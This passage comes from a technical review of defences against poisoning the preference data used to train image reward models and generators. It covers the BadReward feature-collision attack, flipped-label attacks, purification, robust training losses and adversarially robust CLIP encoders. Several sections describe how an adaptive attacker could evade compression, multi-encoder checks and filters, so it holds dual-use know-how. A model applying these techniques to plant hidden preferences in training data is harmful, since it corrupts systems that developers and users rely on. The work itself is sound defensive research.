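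Nightshade's designers also had less reason to avoid detection than someone attacking preference data would. *Nightshade* (2023) points out that a developer who filters out the altered pictures has stopped training on the artist's work, which is what the artist wanted. An attacker on preference data gains nothing from a deleted pair, so they would try harder to hide the alteration. The 99.98% figure is therefore good evidence that feature-matching alterations can leave a recognisable pattern, but weak evidence about the detection rate on preference data.

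*Nightshade* also argues that a detector would have to check millions or billions of images. Scale is much less of a problem for preference data. At an assumed five seconds per image, one graphics card could check all 89,800 images in BadReward's clean dataset in about five days. A dataset of 5 million pairs would need about 13,900 hours of computing, which a large developer could divide among many cards.

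### How cleaning works

A developer can clean the data without finding the poisoned pairs by processing every image so that the alteration stops working. If this succeeds, a poisoned pair even becomes useful, because it now consists of a good fruit bowl, a poor one and a correct label.

JPEG compression erases some parts of an attacker's alteration and enlarges others. It divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. Suppose it rounds a fine pattern's strength to the nearest multiple of 20, and the attacker has added 3 to that strength. If the original strength was 0, the change disappears, because 3 rounds to 0. If the original was 9, the altered strength of 12 rounds to 20, whereas 9 would have rounded to 0.

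Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, so changes of +8 and −8 in adjacent pixels cancel out, but a change that covers a larger area survives. Reward models already resize pictures to fit the encoder, so an attacker has to plan for one fixed resize anyway. Cropping moves the picture relative to the grid of patches that many encoders use, so an alteration computed for one position may work less well in another.

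Random noise alone can be a weak defence against changes of about 4 steps per colour value. A simple encoder might add up 150,000 colour values, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. The attacker chooses the direction of every change so that all of them push the total the same way, by 4 × 150,000 = 600,000. Random noise of 10 steps per value mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by 10 × √150,000, or about 3,900. Noise disturbs real encoders more than this simple one, but the attacker still benefits from coordinating the changes.

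Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The model redraws the lost detail according to what pictures usually look like, so it is unlikely to redraw the attacker's pattern. More noise destroys more of the alteration, but also more of the original picture.

### Does cleaning stop the poison?

Simple processing often defeats the alterations added to protect artwork. Hönig, Rando and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that upscaling and other widely available methods considerably weakened popular protection tools. They concluded from a user study that people could easily get around all existing tools. According to Martin and colleagues, heavily textured works hide an alteration better than flat, evenly coloured ones, so an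 attacker might prefer textured base images.

These results are promising for a developer who wants to clean preference data, but an attacker can make up for weakened images by submitting more of them. Artists lack that option, because a protection tool has failed once someone can imitate the artist's style from the cleaned pictures.

Jian and Yang saw this in preference data for vision-language models. They randomly cropped or resized each poisoned image, then trained Qwen3-VL-2B at poison ratios from 1% to 8%. At 3%, the model still identified Trump as Biden in about 90% of tests, and the attack on traffic lights reached a similar rate at 4%. Without cropping or resizing, the two attacks had succeeded in 80% and 98% of tests, respectively, at a ratio of 2%. The attacker could therefore overcome this defence with about 120 to 250 additional pairs.

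JPEG compression gave more varied results. The attack on Trump's identity still worked at moderate poison ratios, and the one on traffic lights worked at higher ones. The attack on car colours had little success even at high ratios. JPEG files usually store colour in less detail than brightness, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the traffic-light attack also involves colour.

Jian and Yang processed only the poisoned images, but a developer wouldn't know which images those were. Their results therefore don't show how much harm cleaning would do to the other 12,283 pairs. They also seem to have processed each image only once. Taking a new random crop each time the model trains on an image might work better, because the position of the attacker's pattern would keep changing.

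The defences Duan and colleagues tested on image-generator preference data did not include cleaning, but another of their experiments suggests it could help. They varied the limit on pixel changes from 2 to 32 steps out of 255. The collided images shifted the reward strongly only when the limit was about 8 steps or more, and raising it beyond that did little to improve their match with the target's features. Processing that makes the match somewhat worse might therefore stop the attack, unless the attacker compensates with larger changes.

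### When the label no longer fits the image

Cleaning an image rarely makes a classifier's label wrong, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after compression. Preference labels are easier to invalidate because they often depend on fine detail. An annotator may have chosen one picture of a fruit bowl for its sharp textures, which compression blurs, and rejected another because a banana merged into the table. Cropping could remove that banana. Diffusion purification could even repair it, and the reward model would then learn to give a low score to a picture with nothing wrong with it.

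On average, cleaning may make the labels only slightly less reliable. Suppose 65% of labels match what another annotator would choose, and cleaning removes the detail that decided the choice in a tenth of all pairs, leaving those labels no better than chance. The share of matching labels would fall to 63.5%. Martin and colleagues also report that, in some cases, people could not reliably tell cleaned artwork from the unprotected originals. Ban and colleagues already add pixel noise when they train their reward model, for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so some developers evidently accept a small loss of detail. But the affected pairs are the ones that teach a reward model about fine detail, and improving such detail is one of the main purposes of RLHF.

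With GRPO, the developer can process every image before the reward model scores it, both when training the reward model and when tuning the generator. This keeps the scores consistent, but the reward model can't penalise flaws that the processing hides. With DPO, the generator trains on the processed images and may learn to imitate their blur or compression marks. Part of this effect should cancel out, because both images in a pair have the marks and DPO learns from the difference between them.

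A developer who is collecting new votes can avoid the mismatch by cleaning the images before showing them to annotators. For a finished dataset, the developer would have to pay for all the votes again.

Using cleaning only for detection would take less work. The developer computes each image's features before and after processing and flags the images whose features move unusually far. The features of an ordinary fruit bowl should barely move, while those of a collided one should move away from strawberries and back towards plain fruit. Training then uses the original images, so every label still fits. The BadReward and DPOison-VL studies did not test this check either.

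### Attackers who know the defence

The attackers in these preference-data experiments did nothing to evade the defence. Jian and Yang did not design their alterations to survive cropping or compression, but many survived anyway. An adaptive attacker who expects compression can search for an image whose features match the target's after compression. An attacker who expects a second encoder can try to match the target's features under both encoders.

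Glaze's early tests on ordinary image operations were a poor guide to how it would fare against an opponent who could study it. Here the artist is the defender, and the attacker is someone who wants to copy the artist's style. Martin and colleagues recount that Glaze kept some of its effect under compression and moderate rescaling. Hönig and colleagues then tried methods that a determined copier might use, and got around it with ready-made tools. According to *GLEAN* (2024), Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which they said was more resistant to methods that add noise or discard information. *GLEAN* reports that a new cleaning network, trained on pictures from that version, again gave promising results.

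Developers who screen preference data can choose their check after the attacker has submitted the images, and may even use an encoder that did not exist when the attacker made them. Glaze's designers did not have this advantage, because an artist has to publish the protected picture first and copiers can wait for better methods.

Fares and colleagues also use unpredictability. For each image, their method randomly picks the generator and the comparison encoders from a larger pool and slightly changes the encoders' weights. They tested it against an attacker who knows the model, the whole pool and the detection rule, and who tries to produce a chosen false description while keeping the regenerated picture similar to the altered one. The description consists of separate words, so the attacker can't directly calculate how a small pixel change would affect the regenerated picture. Fares and colleagues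 therefore gave the attacker a trained approximation of that step. They report that the check remained useful under these attacks.

A comparable test on preference data would tell the attacker the cleaning method and the pool of encoders, then repeat the study with human annotators. Annotators are needed because matching several encoders, or surviving compression, will probably require larger pixel changes. Annotators in the BadReward study rarely noticed the alterations, but every change stayed within 8 steps. If an attacker needed 20 or 30 steps to get past the checks, people might notice the alteration or prefer the other image, and the poisoned pairs would lose the honest votes they depend on.

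## Do training methods built for wrong labels help when the labels are right?

If screening and cleaning leave poisoned pairs in the data, a developer can still change how the model learns from them. Most robust training methods for preference data assume that some labels are wrong. They limit the influence of pairs that are hard to fit, or they correct for an expected error rate. But a collided fruit bowl that beats a visibly worse picture has a correct label and is easy to fit. The experiments described below tested these methods on text models and simulated robots, so their relevance to image generators has to be inferred from the formulas.

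### Slack for pairs that don't fit

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every preference pair its own correction term, $\delta$, which stands for an annotator's bias or mistake. Their method is called R3M. Write $m = r(p,x_w) - r(p,x_l)$ for the margin, the amount by which the model scores the chosen image above the rejected one. Training then minimizes

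$$-\log \sigma(m+\delta) + \lambda\,|\delta|$$

over both the reward model and the corrections. A positive $\delta$ gives the pair some slack, because the model no longer has to explain the label through the scores alone. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the price of slack. A negative $\delta$ would increase both terms, so the best value is never below zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m+\delta) = 1-\lambda$, and therefore

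$$\delta = \max\left(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - m,\; 0\right).$$

A pair gets slack only if its margin is below $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this threshold is 0, so only pairs that the model ranks the wrong way get slack. At $\lambda = 0.2$ it is 1.39, and many correctly ranked pairs also get some slack.

Pairs with slack still contribute to training. The ordinary ranking loss pushes a pair's two scores apart with strength $1-\sigma(m)$. R3M caps this strength at $\lambda$, which is the exact strength for every pair with slack, and leaves weaker pushes unchanged.

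R3M works as intended on a flipped label. A reward model scores the two fruit bowls 1.1 and −0.4. If a dishonest voter marks the second one as better, the margin is −1.5 and the ordinary push is 0.82. R3M reduces that push to 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, or to 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.2$. With the correct label, the push is 0.18, and R3M leaves it unchanged at either setting.

In the two-feature example, a reward model that has so far learned only from clean pairs has a quality weight of 1.03 and a concept weight of 0. Given a collided pair, it scores the collided image 0.57 above the inferior one, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ the pair gets no slack. The pair's full push of 0.36 goes into the weights, more into the concept weight than the quality weight. As the model learns to reward strawberries, the margin rises to 2.40, even further from the threshold. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.2 would cap the push at first,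 but it would equally cap the push from every clean pair with a similar margin.

Among the collided pairs, R3M gives slack only to those in which annotators rejected the collided image. Annotators in the BadReward study rejected about 8% of the collided images, and each of those votes trains the model to score strawberries lower. Once the model has learned the attacker's preference, these votes look like mistakes, and R3M reduces their influence on training from 0.92 to 0.5.

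The same formulas apply to image generators tuned with DPO. Every pair starts with a margin of 0, so R3M can't distinguish a flipped pair from a correct one until the generator has learned enough from the other pairs to favor the flipped pair's rejected image. This never happens with a collided pair that the generator learns along with the rest.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Another approach, the robust DPO of Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, assumes that each label is wrong with the same known probability $\varepsilon$. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give its loss as

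$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m).$$

Differentiating shows what this does to a single pair. Its push becomes

$$1-\sigma(m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon},$$

which is the ordinary push plus a constant that is the same for every pair. If the mistakes really are random, the extra pushes from right and wrong labels combine so that the average push is what clean labels would have given.

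But the constant does not fade as the model learns. It is 0.125 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so a collided pair that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.92 gets a push of 0.21 instead of 0.08. The correction also treats the honest votes against collided images as part of the expected noise. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ at or above those votes' share, about 8.3%, the correction cancels them completely, and the concept weight in the two-feature example grows for as long as training continues.

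Trimming has a similar problem. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward model only to the fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of comparisons to which it assigns the highest likelihood. Suppose again that a dataset has 44,000 clean pairs and 900 poisoned ones, and that the collided image loses in 75 of the 900. A reward model that has learned the attacker's preference assigns those 75 votes the lowest likelihood. A developer who trims 2% of the data therefore removes all 75, along with about 820 clean pairs, and keeps the 825 poisoned pairs in which the collided image won.

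### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust training prepares a model for data that differ somewhat from the training set. It minimizes the highest loss the model could have on any dataset within a certain distance of the training set. The effect on a suspicious pair depends on how the method measures distance. KLDPO gives more weight to pairs with an above-average loss, so a flipped label counts for more. WDPO adds a penalty that is larger when small changes to the input would change the loss more.

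Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, the reverse of KLDPO. In the version Yang and colleagues tested, a pair's weight is proportional to the predicted probability of its label. A flipped pair with a probability of 0.18 counts about a fifth as much as a collided pair with a probability of 0.92.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, imagine an adversary who can flip up to a share $\rho$ of the probability behind each label. Flipping raises the loss only if the margin is positive, so the worst case has a simple form:

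$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m,0).$$

TPO's added term penalizes confidence. For $\rho$ below 0.5, the best margin between the two scores is $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, or 2.20 at $\rho = 0.1$, and the loss reduces any larger margin. R3M's threshold has the same formula, but R3M limits the pairs below it rather than those above. TPO could therefore restrain a collided pair that the model ranks very confidently.

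The full method also makes small adversarial changes to the prompt's embedding and gives more weight to high-loss groups of examples. It does not change the two answers being compared, so it does not prepare a model for an altered image.

### The strawberry example under four losses

The two-feature example shows how these losses would affect the final reward. Annotators again choose the better image in 65% of clean pairs and the collided image in 91.67% of poisoned pairs. The TPO calculation uses only the loss above.

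| Loss | Quality weight | Concept weight | Score of a good bowl without strawberries | Score of a poor bowl with strawberries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking loss | 1.03 | 2.29 | 1.03 | 2.24 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 1.66 | 2.79 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.05 | 1.16 | 3.28 | 1.16 | 3.08 |
| TPO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.54 | 0.57 | 1.46 |

The poor bowl with strawberries wins under every loss. TPO lowers the concept weight by a third, but it lowers the quality weight by a larger fraction. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't affect the generator. The ratio of the concept weight to the quality weight does affect it, and that ratio is 2.2 under the ordinary loss, 2.8 under robust DPO and 2.7 under TPO.

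R3M is the only method that improves the result, to 1.6. In clean pairs, 35% of votes go against the better picture, and R3M limits their influence, so the model learns to score quality more accurately. Noise-robust training can therefore help a little against this attack, but only by strengthening the honest preferences that compete with the planted one.

### Results on flipped labels

These methods often work on wrong labels, the problem they were designed for. Bukharin and colleagues tuned Llama-2 7B on two ordinary text datasets without adding any errors. Claude 3 Sonnet then compared each tuned model's answers with those of the model before tuning. On dialogue, the tuned model won 64.1% of comparisons with R3M and 59.9% with plain DPO. On summaries, it won 62.1% and 57.7%. R3M gave slack to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Claude 3 agreed with the labels of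 those pairs less often than with the others, so slack evidently goes to doubtful labels.

The team also tested R3M on simulated robots. In one test, they flipped about a quarter of the labels, choosing the pairs with the clearest winner. Without R3M, a running robot reached 9% of the performance it would have had with the true reward. R3M raised this to 21%, which is still poor.

Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in a small dataset of emotional texts and tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on it. Robust DPO did best when the flips were random. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest margins, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at high ones. Jian and Yang chose each method's settings using clean validation data, which the victim of an attack might not have. Their lowest flip rate was five times BadReward's usual poison ratio.

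Yang and colleagues ran the most informative comparison for this purpose, because they trained a linear model on 384 features from a frozen text encoder, which is close in structure to a small reward model on frozen CLIP features. They flipped the labels on 30% of 160,000 text pairs in three ways: at random, in the pairs whose two answers differed most in their features, and in a targeted attack that chose flips that together pushed towards a particular wrong model. The table shows the KL divergence between each resulting model and the one that plain DPO learns on clean data, where 0 means identical.

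| Training method | No flips | Random flips | Flips in pairs that differ most | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| DPO with a penalty on change | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
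| Trim-K with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO took the exact flip rate as an input. With random flips, it was four times closer to the clean model than plain DPO, but with targeted flips it was almost four times further away. Collided pairs are more like targeted flips than random ones, because they all push the model towards the same concept. Results on random noise are therefore a poor basis for choosing a defence against BadReward.

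WDPO and KLDPO look steady across all the attacks, but they were about as far from the clean model even without an attack. Much of their robustness probably comes from learning less from any data, whether the labels are right or wrong. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point has a milder form of the same trade-off.

This trade-off looks worse when the attack is small. In another test, on three datasets of 6,000 training pairs each, Yang and colleagues flipped only 5% of the labels. Plain DPO ended up 0.010 to 0.015 from the clean model, depending on the dataset, while the methods with a penalty ended up 0.023 to 0.039 from it. At a poison ratio of 2%, such a defence might do more harm than good by this measure. However, the measure averages over all kinds of prompts, so it could miss a large effect that occurs only on prompts involving fruit.

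### What accuracy hides

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the data need robust training. Wu flipped random labels in a public dataset of text conversations and trained reward models of two sizes. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average margin was more sensitive. For the 86-million-parameter model, it fell to half its clean value when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and for the 2-billion-parameter model, when 32.6% were wrong.

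When half the labels were wrong, the data contained no information about quality. Picking the best of up to 64 answers with the reward model was then no better than picking at random, even though the picked answer's score kept rising with more candidates. Statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

With collided images, poisoning can even raise measured accuracy if the developer tests on a held-out part of the poisoned dataset. In the two-feature example, the poisoned model agrees with 65% of the votes on clean pairs and 91.67% of those on poisoned pairs. A poison ratio of 2% therefore raises its measured accuracy from 65.0% to 65.5%.

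Wu argues more generally that methods designed for independent random mistakes don't fix errors that follow a pattern. In one test, flipping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when Wu chose the closest calls, but left it largely intact when Wu chose the clearest pairs. Bukharin et al. and Yang et al. found that errors in clear or very different pairs can also do great damage, so the most harmful pattern seems to depend on the model and the data.

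Wu also tested whether people notice a wrong label. In 200 trials, 50 annotators chose between two AI answers and then saw the answer they had rejected, presented as their own choice. They failed to notice in 91% of trials. Asking annotators to confirm their votes is therefore unlikely to catch labels that someone altered afterwards. It would not help against collided images either, because the recorded vote is the one the annotator meant to give.

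### Filters that keep the clear pairs

Developers can also reduce label noise by training only on pairs with a clear winner, but this may favour BadReward's pairs, which are deliberately unequal. Filters for image-generator preference data, such as FiFA, choose pairs by preference margin, text quality and diversity. Duan and colleagues argue that none of these criteria excludes their poisoned pairs.

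The margin depends on who or what measures it. People find the collided image clearly better. A reward model trained on the poisoned dataset also scores it higher, with a margin of 2.40 in the two-feature example, compared with 0.62 for a clean pair. A filter that used this model would keep nearly all the poisoned pairs.

In Duan and colleagues' detector test, a reward model trained on clean data gave a poisoned pair a smaller score gap than a clean one 67% of the time. A filter that used such a model and kept only the pairs with larger gaps would therefore probably remove poisoned pairs at a higher rate than clean ones. It would still miss some poisoned pairs, and it needs a reward model that the attacker has not influenced.

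Bukharin and colleagues tested the riskier version on text data that no attacker had poisoned. They trained a DPO model on the full dataset, dropped the pairs to which that model gave small margins, and trained again. On summaries this did slightly better than R3M, with a win rate of 62.6%. On dialogue it won only 55.1% of comparisons, fewer than plain DPO, presumably because the discarded pairs contained useful information.

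### Can regularization weaken a rare preference?

Duan and colleagues did not test robust training, because it requires retraining the model. They reasoned that most such methods assume noisy feedback, not feedback that an attacker has optimized. In their view, regularization weakens the planted preference, but a model trained with the ranking loss still learns its direction, and online training then amplifies what remains.

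The direction seems right, but this understates how much regularization helps. Suppose we add the common penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the average loss in the two-feature example, with $\mu = 0.01$ and a poison ratio of 2%. The quality weight falls only slightly, from 1.03 to 0.95, because 98% of the pairs support it. The concept weight, supported by only 2% of the pairs, falls from 2.29 to 0.36. A good bowl without strawberries now scores 0.95 and a poor bowl with them scores 0.67, so the better picture again gets the higher score.

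Duan and colleagues' objection still applies when two bowls are equally good, because the one with strawberries scores 0.29 higher and GRPO can amplify that advantage. The penalty also weakens honest preferences that are as rare as the poisoned ones. If only 2% of the pairs show whether people dislike hands with six fingers, the reward model will learn that preference just as weakly.

An information bottleneck works on a related principle. InfoRM, a reward model for text, uses one to discourage the model from relying on irrelevant features of an answer. The network first compresses each input into a short, noisy code and then computes the score from the code alone. Training charges a price for the information in the code, roughly

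$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m) + \beta\,\big(\text{information kept about the two inputs}\big).$$

The bottleneck keeps a feature in its code only if the feature improves predictions by more than the penalty for recording it. In the two-feature example, knowing the quality of the pictures lowers the average loss over the whole dataset by 0.045, and knowing whether they contain strawberries lowers it by a further 0.004. With a suitable penalty, the bottleneck might therefore keep quality and discard strawberries. But a feature that few images have takes little information to record on average, so the penalty on strawberries may be too small to remove them. Strawberries also predict the votes on poisoned pairs very well, so the bottleneck treats them as highly relevant there.

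### Removing pairs without looking at the labels

Yang and colleagues' Trim-K may be more promising against correctly labelled poison, because it does not depend on identifying wrong labels. It removes the $K$ pairs with the largest distance between the features of their two answers, and swapping a label does not change that distance. This is meant to remove the pairs through which an attacker could do the most damage, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

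In the two-feature example, the images in a collided pair are 0.97 apart and those in a clean pair are 0.6 apart, so removing the 900 most distant pairs removes all the poison. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Trim-K did best against flips in the most distant pairs because it removed all of them. Against targeted flips, it removed only 42% and ended up slightly worse than plain DPO, though adding the penalty on change brought it below DPO with the penalty alone.

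Real image features are less favourable than the example. In the BadReward data, the Mahalanobis distance of each pair's feature difference barely separated poisoned pairs from clean ones. Two ordinary pictures from different generators can evidently differ as much as a collided image and its inferior partner. Trim-K uses the plain length of the difference, which might separate the groups better, and a developer who already has the features could check this in minutes. An attacker who expected Trim-K could shorten the distance without changing how people vote by choosing inferior images that resemble the target in everything except quality and the planted concept.

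## Would an encoder that is harder to fool solve the problem?

Feature collision works because a small change to the pixels can move an encoder's features a long way. If the features barely moved, an altered fruit bowl would keep the features of a fruit bowl, and honest votes for it would teach the reward model nothing about strawberries. The developer wouldn't have to find the poisoned pairs. Researchers have built encoders of this kind, mainly to protect vision-language models from altered input images. Nobody seems to have trained an image reward model on such an encoder and then poisoned its preference data, so the evidence is indirect.

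### A limit on how far features can move

Suppose an encoder $f$ never changes its features by more than $L$ times the change in the pixels:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(b)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-b\rVert.$$

The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Let $D$ be the distance between the features of the base image $b$ and those of the target image. If the attacker can move the base image by at most $r$, its features move by at most $Lr$, so they stay at least $D - Lr$ away from the target's. An exact collision is impossible whenever $D > Lr$.

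BadReward limits the change to each colour value, not the total. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every one of them by 8/255 moves the image by

$$r = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2.$$

Ruling out a collision therefore requires $D > 12.2L$. For some target concepts, no encoder can meet this condition. For example, a portrait and the same portrait with thin-framed eyeglasses are only about 11 apart if the frames cover 0.5% of the picture and change the colour values there by 0.4. Their features can then differ by at most $11L$, which is less than the required $12.2L$.

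The bound is this loose because it covers every change of length 12.2, including one that draws the glasses. The attacker can't draw them, because that takes a change of 0.4, or 102 steps out of 255, and the limit is 8. A bound based on the largest change to any single value would fit the attack better, but such bounds are hard to prove for large networks. Larger concepts are less of a problem. Strawberries that cover 5% of the picture at the same contrast produce a change of length 35 or so, so an encoder could in principle register them and still rule out the collision.

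Encoders with a proven limit exist, but they are less accurate. LipSim, a measure of how similar two images look, uses a network with $L = 1$. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) compares it with DreamSim, the measure LipSim was trained to imitate. DreamSim matched people's judgements of similarity 96.2% of the time, while the versions of LipSim matched them 85% to 89% of the time. When an attacker could move the image by a length of 3, a quarter of what BadReward's limit allows, the best version of LipSim agreed with them 53% of the time.

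### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is meant to make an encoder resist attacks in practice, but it doesn't prove that the encoder will. At each training step, the developer searches for the small change to an image that causes the current network's largest error, then trains the network to handle the changed image correctly. Two methods apply adversarial training to CLIP.

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduces TeCoA, a training method that uses labelled photographs. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing its features with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". TeCoA alters each photograph to make the right caption fit as badly as possible, then trains the image encoder to match the altered photograph to that caption.

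FARE, from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels or captions. It looks for the altered image $z$ whose features are furthest from those the original CLIP gives the unaltered image $x$, and trains the new encoder to close the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(z)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

This is close to the reverse of feature collision, in which the attacker moves an image's features towards a chosen target. FARE trains the encoder to resist movement in any direction. This training took two passes over the ImageNet photographs, about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP from scratch.

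Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods on 13 image-classification datasets that neither was trained on. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The number after each method's name is the alteration size used in training.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Altered by up to 2/255 | Altered by up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
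| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The stronger version of FARE lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points, but the loss varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on STL-10 and from 95.2% to 77.7% on CIFAR10, although both have ten everyday classes. It fell by 6 points on pet breeds and by 14 on car models. A reward model's developer would have to measure the loss on the distinctions that matter for image quality, such as whether a hand has the right number of fingers.

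These alterations are also smaller than BadReward's. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) describes earlier work as focused on 1/255 and extends the training range only to 4/255. BadReward became effective at about 8/255, so a defence has to withstand alterations of at least that size.

### What happens at 8/255

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested several encoders of that size in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built each one into LLaVA, a vision-language model, and altered photographs to spoil the captions it wrote. The table gives average CIDEr scores, which measure how well the captions matched those written by people (higher is better).

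| Image encoder | Unaltered | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 |

FARE lost most of its protection. Attacks meant to force a particular caption, which had failed against FARE at 4/255 in Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, largely succeeded again. Newer fine-tuning doesn't seem to change this much. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average caption score only 1.8 points above FARE's at 8/255.

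AdvXLCLIP-L did much better because its developers used adversarial training from the start, on a web-scale collection of captioned images, instead of modifying an already trained CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue that methods like FARE are limited because they keep the new features close to CLIP's. This lets the encoder replace CLIP in a finished system without retraining the rest of the system, but that matters little to reward-model developers, who have to train the small network on top of the encoder anyway. AdvXLCLIP-L is public and the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA, so it looks like the better starting point.

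Malik and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. With the original CLIP, the features of altered and unaltered images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial training of LLaVA, the average similarity was about 0.95. These attacks were meant to ruin captions, not to match a target's features, so a collision might move the features further.

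Adding random noise to the input image raised CLIP's similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 and restored much of the caption quality, even against an attacker who expected noise. Noise helped more than a count of pixel changes would suggest. Malik and colleagues caution that it does not protect against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence.

Unlike noise, replacing the encoder would probably protect a developer against a poisoned public preference dataset aimed at ordinary CLIP, at least until attackers caught up. In Schlarmann and colleagues' experiments, images altered to fool another vision-language model with the original CLIP also fooled LLaVA with the original CLIP, but they had almost no effect once LLaVA used a robust encoder.

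DPO needs a different repair because the attacker targets the encoder that compresses the generator's training images. The generator has learned to work with that encoder's output, so a developer can't replace it with an unrelated network. A FARE-style method would suit this case better, since it is designed to keep the features of unaltered images unchanged. None of these studies tested it on a generator's encoder.

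### Robust encoders as judges of similarity

Scoring a picture is quite different from classifying or captioning one. Croce and colleagues used robust encoders for a more similar task, reproducing people's choices between two images. In the NIGHTS dataset, people see a reference image and two variations and say which variation is more similar to the reference. The encoder chooses the variation whose features are closer to the reference's.

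An ordinary CLIP encoder agreed with people 87.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% after FARE training and 92.3% after TeCoA training. When the attacker could alter the reference image by 4/255, agreement fell to 0% for ordinary CLIP, 74.3% for FARE and 81.9% for TeCoA. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images here, perhaps because it suppresses patterns that people can't see. This result is more encouraging for a judge that has to imitate human taste than the accuracy losses in classification.

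The results on BAPPS, a dataset about distortions in small image patches, are less encouraging. FARE raised agreement on unaltered images from 68.2% to 74.0%, but its agreement under attack was only 19.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Judging image quality involves both objects and low-level features such as blur and texture, and an attacker might find it much easier to corrupt what the reward model learns about the low-level features.

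Croce and colleagues also ran an attack that closely resembles feature collision, at BadReward's limit of 8/255. They altered each picture to move its features towards those of 16 pictures from another class, then looked up its nearest match in a separate collection. One test tried to make safe pictures match pornographic ones, and another tried the reverse. With ordinary CLIP, the nearest match came from the target class 89% of the time in both tests. With a FARE-trained encoder, this happened 34% of the time for safe pictures and 19% for pornographic ones.

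Such a reduction would help less against poisoning than it seems to, because the attacker has the encoder's weights and can check every collided image before submitting it and discard the failures. At a success rate of 34%, getting 900 good collisions takes about 2,600 attempts, which only adds computing time. The attacker can also pick base and target images whose features are already close. A robust encoder has to make good collisions rare even for an attacker who picks the easiest cases, and an average success rate over random images doesn't measure that.

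A more robust encoder makes collisions harder to hide. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels freely until its features matched those of a chosen photograph. The result looked like noise when they used ordinary CLIP, but resembled the subject of the photograph when they used the robust encoder. An attacker who needs larger changes to match the features of strawberries may therefore produce an image that annotators recognise as strawberries.

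### Why averaging encoders is not enough

A single alteration can fool several encoders at once. DreamSim combines the features of three separately trained encoders, but its agreement with people on NIGHTS fell from 96.2% to 0.5% when the attacker searched for one alteration that worked on all three. In the test with pornographic pictures, DreamSim did about as badly as a single ordinary CLIP.

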